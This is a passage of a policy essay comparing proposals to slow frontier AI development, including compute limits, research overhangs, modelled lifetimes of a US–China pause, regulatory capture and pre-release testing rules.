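Unlike MIRI, which tries to block displacement, the AI Futures Project tries to steer it. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for domestic regulation that they called tentative and had worked on for less than a week. One proposal is to move computation from capability research to serving customers. Companies would still compete, but more over service and less over who builds the next model.

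Companies would probably find a limit on research's share of computation easier to accept than idle chips, since they usually have more demand than they can supply. But such a limit weakens as total computation grows. Suppose a rule cut research's share from 50 percent to 10, and a company's chips doubled every six months. After 14 months, the company would be using as many chips for research as it had before the rule. If the government repealed the rule after one year, the company could immediately multiply its research computation by five. Its research would then go about 2.2 times as fast, if research speed rises with the square root of computation, as Gan's models assume. To hold research computation steady, the regulator would have to halve the permitted share every six months.

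Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang, and think that almost any way of slowing AI creates one. A perplexity limit leaves companies with better but unused pretraining methods, which a rival could steal, and holding back releases leaves them with unreleased models. The gap in OpenAI's proposal reduces its overhang, because companies can use some of their progress in post-training. Larsen and colleagues would rather close the gap and limit research into pretraining algorithms too. They also argue that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress reduces safety by more than the delay improved it, and that some limits might never end.

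The plan also depends on distinguishing customers' use of a model from the company's own use, even though both are inference. A company could run thousands of copies of its model as engineers on the next one, and that work might count as serving customers unless the rule defined customers as outsiders. Ord has also warned that companies can let a model reason at length and then train it to reach the same answer quickly, which would allow them to use chips set aside for answering questions to improve their models.

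Adam Karvonen and other researchers showed in 2025 that an inspector can check inference by rerunning a sample of a data center's answers, using the same random numbers, to confirm that the declared model produced them. This could catch a company that claimed to be serving customers while it trained something else on the same chips. The check couldn't show who had asked for an answer or what they did with it.

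No proposal in the table caps the inference used for each answer, although using more is the quickest way to improve a frozen model's answers. A cap would be unpopular with customers and hard to define, since the same long reasoning can be used to prove a theorem or plan a cyberattack. A more practical rule might require companies to test models only on tasks that regulators consider dangerous, using the largest inference budget any customer could buy. That rule would do nothing about models whose weights are public.

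### Why an agreement has a clock

Chips also accumulate while two countries pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

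Now suppose that both countries agree to pause. Either could restart in secret, and the other needs time to notice and respond. The follower's catch-up time shows how long the leader would have. At the start of the pause it is 12 months. But chips keep arriving, with the stock doubling every six months, so a country that breaks the agreement later can move faster from its first day. After 24 months, the follower would need only 5.74 months to reach the frozen frontier, even though the gap in capability is exactly the same. (The time does not fall further because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not its copying.)

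A shorter warning time calls for more monitoring, since countries have to detect cheating sooner. In Gan's example, the warning time falls below 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth to one of the countries. If both countries also do extra safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation is worth more and they gain less by cheating. It lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement doesn't work even on the first day.

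Plan A, the AI Futures Project's longer-term plan, would have the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would count them and audit data centers. The five-year pause is longer than the agreement lasts in any of these variations.

Gan presents the figures as an illustration, and assumes both the value each country puts on cooperation and a constant 12-month warning time for the leader. If that time shrank too, the agreement could fail earlier. Closer rivals can catch up sooner. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That is a bad sign for the American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart, although their government could punish a company that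 cheated.

If an agreement restricts training but leaves companies free to sell inference, they can spend the revenue on more chips, which they could later use to break the agreement. An agreement could slow this buildup by limiting how many new chips each country installs, but then customers would get less service and companies would lose some of the inference sales that made the pause in training tolerable.

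### Rivals outside the agreement

A rule that bound only American companies would be easier to pass than a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt the common objection that China would then overtake them. Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and by its estimate they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. They learn from American models' outputs, copy methods already shown to work and train on some of the same materials. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to follow. Limits on computation or automated research would eliminate a chunk of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Lifland and colleagues make a similar argument and add that Chinese spies would have worse algorithms and models to steal.

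Gan's model partly supports this, since the follower takes twice as long to catch a stopped leader as its six-month lag would suggest. But in the model, the effect also depends on the kind of domestic rule. If the follower keeps racing, a waiting period before new models can help with research lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raises the world's. The wait slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and its systems are very capable but less safe. Requiring a minimum share of computation to go to other uses spreads the delay more evenly. These results weigh against Amodei's waiting period if only the United States adopts it, but less so if China adopts one too.

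Even if China never took the lead, its public models would keep competing with American products, so companies bound by the rule would still have a reason to hurry their next release.

### Capture and checking

Other critics worry about who would write the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, argues that Amodei wants to align AI but has no plan for aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that rules only companies with many lawyers can afford to follow would let today's leading companies shut out newcomers.

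Amodei's proposal partly addresses the risk of regulatory capture. Smaller companies would be exempt, states could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules could still be sued for harm they caused, so the regulator would not be the only check. But a startup that reached the frontier would face the full cost of complying at once. The risk of capture also depends on what the rule limits. A threshold on capability would let trailing companies catch up with Anthropic, which an incumbent would not normally want, while a limit on new pretraining could protect whoever already has the best pretrained model.

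On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite worry, that the rules would bind too little. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and he says Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's law and another that it takes seriously. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would not need a schedule of thresholds, but someone would still have to decide which models came close to superintelligence.

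If passed, Amodei's law would largely answer the complaint at Tech Trenches that outsiders cannot audit Anthropic's pause. Evaluators inside each company could see training schedules and report a breach to an agency that could stop the run. Nobody has proposed giving American inspectors this much access to Chinese companies, but Gan's calculation suggests that the two governments would have to agree on something close to it within a year or two of starting a pause.

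### Testing before release

Most of the documented cuts to safety effort come just before release, and three of the designs would do little about them. MIRI's draft treaty would let a company release anything trained within the caps after a day's testing, though the caps would at least mean fewer new models to test. A perplexity limit alone would also allow such brief testing, as would a rule that moves chips to customers. The chip rule might worsen the cuts by raising the rewards for a new product.

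Amodei's proposed law would cover release directly by having outsiders test each frontier model and letting a regulator block it. The AI Futures Project has also considered a government cap on the risk each company poses, as estimated by outside assessors. Pachocki asks developers to agree on how to evaluate very capable models, and to have outsiders or colleagues look for flaws in the safety case for each one by the time anyone first uses it. This would cover internal use as well as sale, but Pachocki is asking for shared norms rather than a rule.

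None of these proposals sets a minimum testing period. A company could still rush its own tests and rely on the regulator's, and an understaffed regulator could come under the same pressure as today's outside testers, who sometimes get only days with a model. A fixed testing period for every substantial update, including those made only by post-training, would remove the advantage of testing for less time than a rival. It would also delay security fixes unless those were exempt, and companies would argue over what counted as substantial.

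Delaying releases for longer would also deprive Chinese companies of new American models to learn from, which ChinaTalk considers useful. If following American models gives Chinese companies about six months of progress, a six-month delay would deprive them of about six months of new models, and the balance between the two countries might barely change. But the delay would not slow progress inside American companies, which could use the unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei's waiting period would limit that use for up to 90 days, so a longer release delay would need a longer waiting period.
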